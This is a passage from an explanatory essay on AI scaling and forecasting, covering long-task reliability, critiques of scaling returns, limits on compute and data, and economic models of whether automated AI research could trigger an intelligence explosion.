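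Sinha and colleagues ran this test on models with 4 to 32 billion parameters from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families. The models answered without writing out any reasoning first. All but the two smallest did the first step almost perfectly, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had the correct total less than half the time. Larger models lasted many more turns than smaller ones, and the benefit of size did not seem to shrink. Sinha and colleagues did not fit a scaling law because they had at most four sizes from any one family.

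The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant throughout a task. In the experiment, it fell as the task went on, partly because the models' own mistakes made further mistakes more likely. To show this, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The more errors they inserted, the worse the models did. Models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the record had no errors, but errors still made them worse. Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not get worse, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

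Written reasoning also greatly increased the number of steps a model could do in a single turn. At 80% accuracy, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't do more than six steps, while R1, the reasoning version of the same model, did over 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Grok 4 384, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If accuracy per step was constant, GPT-5 made one error in about 9,800 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet one in about 1,900. Those rates correspond to step accuracies of 99.99% and 99.95%, a small difference that let GPT-5 do a task five times as long.

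Adding up numbers is much simpler than running a software project, and Sinha and colleagues call success at their task necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. Real tasks offer many possible actions and often have several correct plans. A worker can also often notice a mistake and undo it, which the experiment's scoring doesn't allow. In the single-turn version, a model could shorten the task by adding numbers in parallel. The experiment supports the general point that flattening scores on short questions are poor evidence that the ability to do long tasks is flattening, but it doesn't measure how fast the length of real tasks that models can complete is growing.

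### Steady progress and exponential inputs

Toby Ord accepts much of this arithmetic but draws a more pessimistic conclusion. According to *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, an online discussion of his essays, he found that a constant chance of failure for each minute a task would take a human can explain why AI agents do worse on longer tasks. This is the step formula with minutes in place of steps. On that model, an agent that completes one-hour tasks 50% of the time would complete 19-minute tasks 80% of the time, and tasks of less than a minute 99% of the time.

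In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, Ord agrees that scaling has worked and that larger models produced clearly better text than GPT-2. His main objection is that the scaling laws behind this success show extremely poor returns on compute. He reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the accuracy of its model o1 on a mathematics competition appears to improve smoothly with compute. The compute axis is logarithmic, so each equal step to the right multiplies the amount of compute. On a linear axis, the same results would rise quickly and then flatten.

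In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord (2025) makes a related argument about reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training rewards its successes. Developers relied heavily on this method once they began to build reasoning models. Ord argues that it scales surprisingly poorly, and that most of its benefit comes from letting a model reason longer before it answers. The developer pays for that extra reasoning every time somebody uses the model. Ord therefore expects less progress from larger training runs than many people had assumed, and longer timelines.

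One reply to Ord is that he measures the gains on the wrong scale. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the economic value of an AI system may depend on the length of the tasks it can do, because employers usually pay people for their time. If so, a small fall in error could justify a large cost. This is plausible for some work, but it concerns what the gains are worth, so Ord's claim about what they cost still stands.

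The LessWrong post *thoughts on toby ords ai scaling series* suggests that expensive reasoning may matter most at a threshold. Logarithmic returns would limit everyday use, where people want cheap answers, but would matter much less if a single $100,000 query could solve an open research problem that no number of $100 queries could. The post leaves open whether such thresholds exist. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) distinguishes between spending the extra reasoning on customers' questions and using it inside the laboratory as part of training the next model. In the second case the developer pays once, and every later user may benefit.

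Inputs have in fact grown exponentially. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency triples, effective compute grows more than thirteenfold, and the 90-fold increase that halves the reducible error takes about 21 months. Progress can therefore be fast and regular despite poor returns, as long as both inputs keep growing at these rates. Ord's argument doesn't establish when progress will slow, but it does show that progress depends on growing inputs, so the supply of compute is the next thing to examine.

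### The 2024 reports of a wall

In November 2024, several news outlets reported that the newest large models at OpenAI and other developers were improving less than expected. Many commentators concluded that pre-training, the long initial phase of learning to predict text, had reached its limit. OpenAI had released a preview of its first reasoning model, o1, two months earlier.

The closest public test of the reports was GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 after a larger pre-training run that was the main source of its gains. It scored 2.09 on the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, against 1.77 for GPT-4o and 1.60 for the original GPT-4, so more pre-training still helped. But o1 had already reached 2.28 by reasoning at length, and o3 and GPT-5 followed in 2025 with 2.51 and 2.65. By Ho and colleagues' rough conversion, the step from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 corresponds to a threefold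 increase in time horizon, and the step from GPT-4o to o1 corresponds to more than a sixfold increase. Scores kept rising in 2026, and the best ECI score that June was about 20 points above o1's.

The evidence fits a narrow reading of the reports, that pre-training no longer offered the best return on extra compute, better than the mistaken reading that AI progress was ending. Ord wrote in October 2025 that the growth of pre-training compute had stalled. That alone is weak evidence about returns, since a developer may stop enlarging a model for other reasons, such as the cost of running it. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that developers now deliberately train small models on far more text than the roughly 20 tokens per parameter that minimise the loss for a given training budget, because small models are cheaper to use.

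The episode supports the sceptics' view that a single method runs into diminishing returns. It also shows the risk of forecasting the whole field from one method, because developers moved their compute to a second method that could not have been predicted from the pre-training curve. The success of reasoning models does not guarantee that developers will find a third.

### What could slow the growth of compute

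Compute for frontier training runs has grown faster than the supply of chips. According to estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues, the world's total AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, while training compute grows four- to fivefold. The largest runs can outgrow the total for a while if developers give them a larger share of their chips or train for longer, but not indefinitely. If growth in training compute slowed to 3.3-fold a year, its contribution to ECI, at the slope given above, would fall from about 10 points a year to about 8. At 1.5-fold growth, it would be under 3.

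Funding could run short before chips do. AI developers' revenue has roughly tripled each year, with Anthropic as a notable exception, but outside investors still pay for most of their spending. Compute therefore depends on investors' expectations, which can change faster than revenue. In the longer run, the size of the economy limits spending on AI, which cannot keep multiplying while total output grows by a few per cent a year. Better AI might increase output enough to raise that limit. So far its measured effect on output is small, and in a survey of over 5,000 executives, nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years.

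Data centres also need sites, power and local consent. Cunningham and colleagues list power among the possible constraints on further growth. In the United States, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and the projects cancelled for this reason over three years were worth $85 billion. These cancellations alone do not show that total construction has slowed.

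The scaling laws also require more text, ten times as much for a hundredfold increase in compute if model size and data should grow equally. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a model with 10 trillion parameters would need 292 trillion tokens by one method and 1,426 trillion by another, about 200 and 1,000 times the amount they used for Chinchilla. Training such a model would take tens of thousands of times Gopher's compute, so the requirement is distant, and the gap between the two projections shows how uncertain it is.

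Researchers disagree about how soon a shortage of good text would matter. Cunningham and colleagues cite one group that finds most algorithmic progress lets a model learn more from the same data, in which case data need not become a bottleneck. They also cite the researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that most algorithmic progress is progress in data, including better filtering of the text used in pre-training. Filtering looks like a one-time gain, but developers can keep buying or producing the tasks and examples used in later training, and AI systems may help make them. Few estimates exist of what developers spend on data, so outsiders can't tell how quickly its cost is rising.

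### How much a slowdown would delay progress

Whitfill and colleagues worked out what slower growth in compute would do to METR's time horizon. In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute. Algorithmic efficiency improves through research, which gets harder as methods improve and whose only input is compute for experiments. Once efficiency has settled into steady growth, the result is

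growth of time horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + (λ/β) × growth of experimental compute).

Here γ is the percentage gain in time horizon from 1% more effective compute, about 0.45 in their estimate. λ/β is the growth in efficiency from each percentage point of growth in experimental compute. If training and experimental compute both grow half as fast, so does the time horizon. Slower compute growth holds back both training runs and the search for better methods.

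They supported the model with 30 data points from the Llama and Qwen families. On logarithmic scales, the plot of time horizon against training compute was close to a straight line over about four orders of magnitude, though it levelled off a little at the top. They don't regard the evidence as decisive. The model implies that algorithmic efficiency grew about 3.5-fold a year, but this estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from about 2-fold to 37-fold.

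The forecast uses OpenAI's 2025 spending projections, in which compute grows at roughly its past rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that. AI systems would then reach 50% reliability on one-month tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 on the unbroken trend. They would reach 80% reliability on those tasks seven years later than the trend implies. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. If the levelling-off at the top of the line is real, the delays would be longer still, and the one-week milestone at 50% reliability would slip by seven years instead of two.

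A forecast like this is very sensitive to the growth rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gives an example that starts from o1's time horizon of 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days. Reaching a time horizon of one month takes eight doublings, or 4.8 years. If o1's time horizon had been twice as long, the date would come only 218 days sooner, but if the doubling time were twice as long, it would come 4.8 years later.

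The same sensitivity weakens the forecast by Whitfill and colleagues, which relies on the seven-month doubling time of 2019 to 2025. If the time horizon has instead doubled every four months since o3's release in April 2025, as the recent ECI line would imply, it would grow from o3's 110 minutes to one month in mid-2027. That is before the projected slowdown in compute begins, so most of that delay would disappear. Milestones far beyond one month would still come later than the trend implies.

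The model also assumes that research effort, whether by humans or AI, does not affect the pace of algorithmic progress, which rules out self-sustaining acceleration. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their forecast to the period before any such acceleration begins. When they added human researchers to the model, halving the growth of compute cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* likewise predicts that limits on compute will slow progress somewhat and that greater investment in algorithms will offset part of the slowdown. It also predicts that AI will automate a substantial part of AI research once time horizons reach tens of hours. If automated research finds better methods fast enough, developers could keep raising effective compute even while the supply of chips grows slowly.

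## Whether ideas for better AI get harder to find faster than AI can supply them

Whether automated research can outpace the growing difficulty of finding new methods depends largely on r, the returns to research effort. Progress speeds up if r is above 1, because AI then adds effort faster than the difficulty rises, and slows down if r is below 1.

### How fast research productivity has fallen

The best-known measurements come from Bloom, Jones and colleagues, who published *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* in 2020. They split growth into two factors:

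growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" counts researchers across the whole economy by dividing research spending by the average earnings of graduates, so that a rise in pay does not look like a rise in effort. If growth holds steady while the number of researchers rises, each researcher must be contributing less.

They found this pattern almost everywhere they looked, and the eighteenfold fall for chips is the best-known case. Research productivity fell by about 5% a year for the yields of major crops and by about 3.5% a year for new drugs. For the United States as a whole, they found that total factor productivity, the part of output that extra workers and machines do not explain, rose by 1.41% a year between 1948 and 2014, while research effort rose by 5.15% a year.

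These declines in research productivity, which sceptics often cite against an intelligence explosion, are compatible with almost any value of r. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times. Each doubling of effort came with about five doublings of output, so r was about 5. In the whole economy, effort grew 3.7 times as fast as productivity, so r was about 0.27. Research productivity fell at broadly similar rates in the two cases, but r differs almost twentyfold because chips improved so much more. Chips did not set off an explosion, since people did the research and denser chips did not add researchers in proportion.

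The figure for the whole economy is also uncertain. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) reexamined the data of Bloom and colleagues, and a statistical test could not rule out that research effort has no effect on productivity. Research effort and productivity both rise so steadily that 66 years of data carry about as much information as three independent observations for separating the effect of effort from the effect of rising difficulty. Erdil and colleagues conclude that anyone who believes more researchers drove this growth must have other reasons for believing it. Such reasons exist, since it would be odd if research did nothing for productivity, but they don't give a precise value of r.

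### A model of automated research

Most estimates of r for AI use an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ.

A is software quality, usually measured by algorithmic efficiency, and E is research effort, such as the number of researchers. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ describes how much it helps to add researchers who work at the same time. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the pace of progress, because people duplicate each other's work or wait for each other.

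Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = E^λ / A^β.

With β = 1, a fixed research staff's percentage rate of software improvement halves each time A doubles. To keep the growth rate constant, the developer has to increase E so that E^λ rises as fast as A^β. A then doubles λ/β times for every doubling of E, a ratio called r.

Now let AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, consider two ways in which E could rise with A. If A measures how efficiently a developer can run a model, doubling A lets the developer run twice as many copies. If A measures how efficiently a developer can train a model, doubling A produces a more capable system but no extra copies. In that case they have to assume that effective research effort rises in proportion to the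 gain, which they call potentially questionable. Either way E = kA, where k is a constant, and so

growth rate of A = k^λ A^(λ−β).

As software improves, the growth rate rises if λ is greater than β (equivalently, if r > 1), stays constant if λ equals β, and falls if λ is less than β.

The automated workforce could be very large from the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about ten trillion tokens a day. In one benchmark of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. At that rate, they calculate, the chips could supply the equivalent of 20 million researchers, within a factor of ten either way, compared with the thousands that AI companies now employ. The estimate assumes that an AI system as good as an expert researcher would cost no more to run than today's systems.

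### Three worked cases

Suppose β = 1, so that λ = r, and the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(r−1), so each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. The table gives the total time in months.

| Doublings of A | Total improvement | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
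| 2 | 4 times | 10.0 | 9.0 | 7.7 |
| 5 | 32 times | 35.6 | 22.5 | 12.6 |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 136 | 45 | 14.9 |
| 20 | about 1 million times | 1,227 | 90 | 15.3 |

At r = 0.7, each doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the last. Growth slows but never stops, and it takes just over a century to complete twenty doublings. At r = 1, every doubling takes 4.5 months. At r = 1.5, each takes 0.71 times as long as the last, and the times add up to a finite total:

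4.5 / (1 − 0.707) = 15.4 months.

By then the formula has gone through infinitely many doublings. Its predictions become impossible long before that date. The twentieth doubling would take about four and a half hours, whereas a large training run can take three months or more. The equation doesn't include time spent waiting for results, so with enough researchers it allows any amount of progress in any length of time.

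Ho and Whitfill (2025) point out in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that even infinitely many brilliant researchers could not make infinite progress in five minutes. They would still have to run experiments and wait for the results, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Economists wrote the equation for economies in which research effort and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, and an intelligence explosion would take it far outside that range. The equation is therefore useful for showing that progress would speed up until something it leaves out began to limit it, but the date at which it diverges is not a forecast.

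Progress could speed up sharply for a while even if r is below 1. If r is 0.7 and automation suddenly multiplies research effort by a hundred, the growth rate in the model jumps 25-fold. It falls again as ideas get harder to find, but the first fifteen doublings take about 17 months, instead of more than five and a half years at the old pace. Ho and Whitfill note that r mainly determines what happens in the long run. A sceptic who expects r to be below 1 therefore still needs a reason to expect the initial jump to be small. One possible reason is that the model sets no limit on how much research can be done in parallel, so the real speedup from a hundred times as many researchers might be far less than 25-fold.

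### How researchers estimate r

The quickest method, used above for chips, is to divide the growth rate of output by the growth rate of effort. It works if both have grown steadily for a long time, but can mislead badly if they have not.

Erdil and colleagues show this with Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They used 255 measurements of its strength between 2013 and 2024, along with daily counts of the tests its developers ran on proposed changes. They converted strength into efficiency, counting about 99 Elo points as a doubling. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, so the quick method gives an r of about 2.4. When they fitted the full equation to the same data, including the sudden jump in 2020 when the program began to use a small neural network, r was 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The quick estimate therefore implies acceleration, while the careful one implies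 a slowdown, although it is not clearly below 1.

Chess has the best data. For two fields of AI and two older kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only one number each for progress, an average doubling time. The older kinds of software were SAT solvers, which look for a way to make a logical formula true, and linear programming solvers, which find the best allocation of resources under a set of constraints. As a proxy for research effort, the researchers counted the people who had published papers in each field.

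| Field | Efficiency doubled every | Central estimate of r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

A single number cannot determine several unknowns, so they used Bayesian inference. They started from a broad initial guess, which put r between 0.03 and 37.5 with 90% probability, and narrowed it with their one observation. They warn that the results depend on the initial guess and that so little data can't show whether the equation fits at all.

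Some of the doubling times are also rough. The roughest is the two-year figure for SAT solvers, which is used for the highest estimate in the table. Erdil and colleagues got it by combining Moore's law with a study's finding that better algorithms had helped at least as much as better hardware.

Ho and Whitfill used the same method for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. Language models have the highest estimate and the only 90% range that is entirely above 1, from 1.07 to 3.21. The ranges for the other two fields start at 0.73 and 0.38.

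They then tried to measure effort at OpenAI directly. From late 2022 to 2025, its spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. They gave compute two thirds of the weight, because they estimated that it took about that share of research spending. Over the same period, the efficiency of training language models grew about threefold a year. In natural logarithms,

r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96.

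Estimates of r for language models are well above 1 if based on counts of papers and just below 1 if based on OpenAI's inputs. The second figure is lower because OpenAI's inputs grew faster than the published literature. Both cover a period when researchers had more and more compute for experiments. Ho and Whitfill calculate that, under one common assumption about how labour and compute combine, holding compute fixed would divide every estimate by about three, leaving them all below 1.

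Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used such estimates in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025) to forecast progress after AI has taken over AI research. Their simulation assumes that compute stays constant, that research labour rises in proportion to software quality, and that half of recent AI progress came from software and half from more compute. With compute fixed, software therefore has to improve twice as fast as before to keep AI progress at its old pace. Even so, they thought it about 60% likely that more than three years of progress would happen in less than one year, and about 20% likely that more than ten years' worth would. These percentages combine the model with their own guesses about the initial speed-up, the distance to the limits of software, and r, so they aren't a separate measurement.

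### What could make the estimates wrong

Neither way of counting research effort captures all the work that went into language models. Ho and Whitfill give the example of residual connections, which let information skip over parts of a neural network. Language models depend on them, but the inspiration came largely from computer vision, so a count of language papers leaves that work out. A count of OpenAI's staff and chips leaves out academic research. Academic inputs have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would lower the measured growth of effort and therefore raise r, unless ideas from outside the large companies contribute little because they often fail at large scale.

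The growth of compute could bias the estimates in the opposite direction. Some methods, such as the transformer, help much more at large scale, so some of the gains attributed to research may have come from added compute. Chan and colleagues expect r to be lower once compute grows slowly, as it would in a software-only explosion.

The output measures have gaps too. Most estimates cover only pre-training efficiency. They leave out improvements in later training and in the tools and instructions around a model, and counting them would tend to raise r. They also assume that software has improved at a constant rate, though reasoning models may have sped this up.

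It is also unclear how much a more intelligent researcher contributes compared with more researchers of the same ability. Ho and Whitfill point out that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would achieve very little. If a small gain in intelligence is worth many extra researchers, the true returns are higher than the models suggest. But if A is meant to measure intelligence, it may have grown much more slowly than efficiency has, in which case the returns are lower.

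These errors don't all bias the estimates in the same direction, so one can't simply correct for them. Ho and Whitfill think that statistical analysis of existing data has yielded most of what it can, and propose experiments. For example, a company could give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much each group improved its algorithms. Chan and colleagues ask AI companies to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI systems that do research. Either the experiments or the reports would help separate the contribution of ideas from that of chips.

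Better data on the past still wouldn't show how long r will keep its value. If software quality has a ceiling, doublings must eventually stop, so r has to fall below 1 before software reaches that ceiling. Chan and colleagues accept this and say that nobody knows how much progress is possible before then. An explosion needs r to stay above 1 for many more doublings, and estimates from the last decade can't show where r will fall below 1.

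### A tenfold faster pace

Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, calculated what the estimates would imply if they held. Averaging Ho and Whitfill's central values across the three fields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so their ratio, r, is about 1.39. Each doubling of software quality would then multiply its growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling would take 76% as long as the one before. Software quality would have to double about 8.5 times for its growth rate to rise tenfold.

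They start with a doubling time of 4.5 months, a recent estimate for the efficiency of training. Nine doublings then take

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

After that, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The calculation begins when AI has fully automated the research, and assumes that r stays constant and nothing else slows progress. Chan and colleagues state both assumptions and list compute, data, hard-to-automate tasks and slow training runs as possible bottlenecks. According to Cunningham and colleagues, whose calibration they cite, AI's contribution to research had not yet reached the point of self-sustaining acceleration.

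The 17-month figure is sensitive to its inputs. Changing one or two of them at a time gives the following results.

| Values | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|
| As Chan and colleagues have them | 17 months |
| r = 1.9, with β = 1 | 9 months |
| r = 1.2, with β = 1 | 31 months |
| The same r of 1.39, with λ = 1 | 23 months |
| First doubling takes 7.6 months | 29 months |
| r = 0.96 | never |

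The two rows in the middle change λ and the first doubling. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, and Ho and Whitfill themselves call values above 1 unrealistic. They hope that the ratio r is still about right even though the data can't determine the two exponents separately. But the speed of an acceleration depends on the difference λ − β as well as on the ratio. A first doubling of 7.6 months corresponds to efficiency tripling every year, the rate Ho and Whitfill used in their OpenAI estimate.

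The central estimates based on papers therefore reasonably support a tenfold speed-up within one to three years of full automation, but the estimate based on OpenAI's own inputs does not. The calculation also comes close to the point where the equation fails. With the same values, the ninth doubling would take about 16 days, and the formula would go to infinity two months later. To reach the tenfold pace, software would have to become about 360 times as efficient, with r holding steady throughout. Gains that large have happened before, such as the 700-fold gain since GPT-2, but only while compute was also growing.

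### How long each round of improvement takes

Ord agrees that the standard equation can produce explosive growth, but he argues that it makes growth towards infinity look too easy. The equation treats improvement as continuous, so that every tiny gain immediately speeds up the search for the next. A real AI system can only help with research once somebody has finished building it. He replaces the equation with separate rounds:

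capability after the next round = present capability + the gain from this round.

Capability can become infinite by a given date only if infinitely many rounds of improvement fit in before that date, because it is still finite after any finite number of rounds, however fast the gains grow. In an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, each doubling of computer speed also doubles the speed of the artificial researchers who produce the next one. The rounds take two years, one year, six months and so on, so infinitely many fit into four years. This works only if the rounds shorten quickly enough. If they took 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total length would grow without limit and there would be no such date. The gains don't have to grow, since adding the same amount of capability each round is enough if the rounds shorten fast enough.

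In the worked case with r = 1.5, the continuous equation puts software quality at about 1,800 times its starting level in month 15. If the gains take effect only once a month, quality reaches about 32 times its starting level by then, and if they take effect every three months, about 10 times. Growth in both of these versions is still faster than exponential, but neither reaches infinity in finite time. The monthly version passes 250 times the starting level by month 18.

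Ord therefore thinks that when the gain per round rises more than in proportion to capability, growth will normally outrun every exponential without reaching infinity. He doubts that anyone can make generation times arbitrarily short. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) considered AI systems that make each successor quicker to train than the last. Ord accepts that this could work for a while but expects training time to hit a minimum. On the path he sketches, growth accelerates until training time reaches that minimum and then continues as a fast exponential, provided that every round improves capability by the same percentage.

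So r alone doesn't determine how fast an explosion would be. The same value of r leads to very different outcomes if rounds take a week than if they take three months. Ord suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pre-training and reinforcement learning. These figures should be easier to obtain than r, since a company knows how long its training runs take.

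Ord uses r for the exponent 1 + λ − β, not for the ratio λ/β, which can cause confusion. Both exceed 1 when λ is greater than β, so either shows whether growth accelerates, but their values can differ widely. With λ = 1 and β = 0.2, roughly the values for chips, the ratio is 5 and the exponent is 1.8.

Ord also questions whether these models describe an intelligence explosion. When A measures efficiency, the model describes a growing number of artificial researchers who are no cleverer than the first. He calls this a labour explosion and treats it as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent. But he doubts that current methods would succeed at everything, even with unlimited compute. Much recent progress has come from training on tasks where a program can check the answer, and performance may level off on other tasks. Software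 efficiency could then rise a thousandfold while AI systems remained worse than people at some kinds of work.

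## Inputs that could hold back automated research

An AI company that could run millions of automated researchers would still need chips for their experiments, months for each large training run, and data on the problems it wanted its systems to solve. Any of these inputs is a bottleneck if it limits progress no matter how plentiful the others are. Compute for experiments has received the most attention, because researchers who can't test their ideas may achieve little. But researchers may need fewer experiments if they design them more carefully and discard weak ideas earlier.

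### A hundredfold rise in research labour

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs uses σ% more compute per worker. When σ is above 1, the two inputs substitute well for each other. When it is below 1, extra labour is worth little without extra compute, and when it is 0, a company has to use the two in fixed proportions, like car bodies and steering wheels.

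A standard formula combines compute for experiments, K, and research labour, L, into total research effort, F. With equal weights, it is

F = (½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)).

Start with one unit of each, so that F is 1, then raise labour to 100 and leave compute at 1. If σ = 2, the exponent inside the bracket is ½, and

F = (½ × 1 + ½ × 10)² ≈ 30.

If σ = 0.5, that exponent is −1, and

F = 1/(½ × 1 + ½ × 0.01) ≈ 1.98.

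| σ | Effort with 100 times the labour | Effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 7.5 | 512 |
| 1 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 30 | no limit |

With σ at 0.5, adding researchers can at most double total effort. With σ at 0.9, the limit is 512 times the starting level, and a tenfold rise in effort takes about 220 times the labour. The 20 million researcher-equivalents in Chan and colleagues' estimate would be thousands of times the staff of today's AI companies. A critic who wants to rule out a tenfold speed-up on these grounds therefore has to show that σ is well below 1.

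### Estimates from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what σ implies for runaway progress when compute is fixed and AI labour grows as methods improve. If σ is above 1, labour can substitute for compute, and progress accelerates without end whenever r, the returns to research effort, is above 1. If σ is exactly 1, endless acceleration requires r multiplied by labour's weight in research to exceed 1. Ho and Whitfill's warning that fixed compute could cut their estimates to a third follows the same logic. If σ is below 1, research effort has an upper limit, so progress accelerates without end only if ideas get easier to find as methods improve. Human researchers alone could then set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

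To estimate σ, they collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024, a total of 27 company-years. Headcounts came from a commercial database, and the price of compute came from chip rental rates. Wages came from financial statements where possible, and otherwise from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. They then compared changes in compute per employee with changes in the price of labour relative to compute. Over the decade, compute became much cheaper relative to staff, and the companies used much more of it per employee. This gave a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so compute and labour appear to substitute very well for each other.

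Their second model allows for the possibility that experiments must grow with the models they are meant to improve. A test that was informative for GPT-2 may reveal little about a model that takes thousands of times as much compute to train. Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford:

E = x × research compute / training compute,

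where x reflects how much researchers can learn from smaller experiments. The same companies now gave a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of near-frontier experiments also rises.

The two answers differ because the price of a calculation fell while the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages. In both models, companies shifted their spending from staff towards compute. If companies needed calculations, they were replacing staff with compute as it became cheaper. If they needed frontier-sized experiments, they were spending a growing share on them despite the rising price, presumably because their staff could not do without them.

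Neither estimate is reliable enough to settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024 and applied this ratio to every company and year. Their second model therefore assumes that the number of frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that its estimate could be badly wrong. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Epoch AI estimates that 90% of OpenAI's 2024 research and development compute went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. An error in the ratio would distort the result only if the true ratio varied, because a constant factor drops out of the calculation.

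The first model has better data but fails a test of its assumption that raw compute is the right measure. If that were true, accounting for the size of frontier training runs should have left σ unchanged, but σ fell from 2.58 to −0.10. Calculating compute prices another way lowered the first estimate to 0.89, below the dividing line, though judging by the table, a bottleneck that weak would probably still allow a large speed-up. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

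### Better methods that need more compute

Compute can also limit how much researchers gain from a new method after they find it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which traced most efficiency gains up to 2023 to the transformer and a better balance between model size and data, measured how these gains vary with scale. The researchers trained transformers and LSTMs, the kind of network that transformers replaced, with up to 29 million parameters. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Extending the curves to the compute developers used in 2023 gives a gain of about 350 times.

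The smaller changes tested in the study, such as new optimisers and activation functions, added little. The gains from different changes also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains from all the changes, including the transformer, predicts that a small model would be 22 times as efficient as the LSTM, but the model that combined them was only 8 times as efficient. The study accounts for a 3,360-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 at the scale of 2023 models. For training runs about a million times smaller, the gain may have been only 20-fold.

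Past efficiency growth may therefore be a poor guide to what research could achieve with fixed compute. If a series of ever larger models all share one modern design, their efficiency relative to LSTMs rises by about 63% a year, because the transformer's advantage grows with size. They remain about twice as efficient as a plain transformer throughout. The comparison with LSTMs shows rapid algorithmic progress even though nobody discovers anything after the first model.

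Cunningham and colleagues express the problem in a formula. Researchers usually assume that capability is C = A × T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. An extreme alternative is

C = min(A, T) × T,

in which better methods help only as long as there is enough compute to exploit them. Suppose T is 100. Raising A from 10 to 100 raises C from 1,000 to 10,000 in both models. Raising A again, to 1,000, brings C to 100,000 in the usual model but leaves it at 10,000 in the alternative, because the smaller of A and T is still 100. Automated researchers could keep inventing better methods without any effect on capability until the company had more compute. With T at 1,000, the same methods would bring C to a million.

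Cunningham and colleagues also suggest why the future might differ from the past. Developers expected more compute every year, so they had more reason to look for methods that work at large scale than for others. If compute stopped growing, researchers could look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Economists call this response to incentives directed technical change. The reply is plausible, but there is no evidence yet of how large the gains would be.

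The case for a bottleneck is also less certain than the 350-fold figure suggests. That figure was extrapolated over several orders of magnitude from very small models, and more careful tuning might have improved the LSTMs. The study covers training efficiency only up to 2023, so it leaves out reasoning models and most of the methods behind them.

### Using less compute, or earning more

In Whitfill and Wu's second model, the factor x stands for learning from small experiments. If results from runs a thousandth the size of a frontier run also hold at frontier scale, a company can do a thousand times as many experiments on the same chips. But human researchers already use small experiments, and a high but constant x gives only a one-time increase in the number of experiments. To remove the bottleneck, AI systems would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large runs from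 ever smaller ones.

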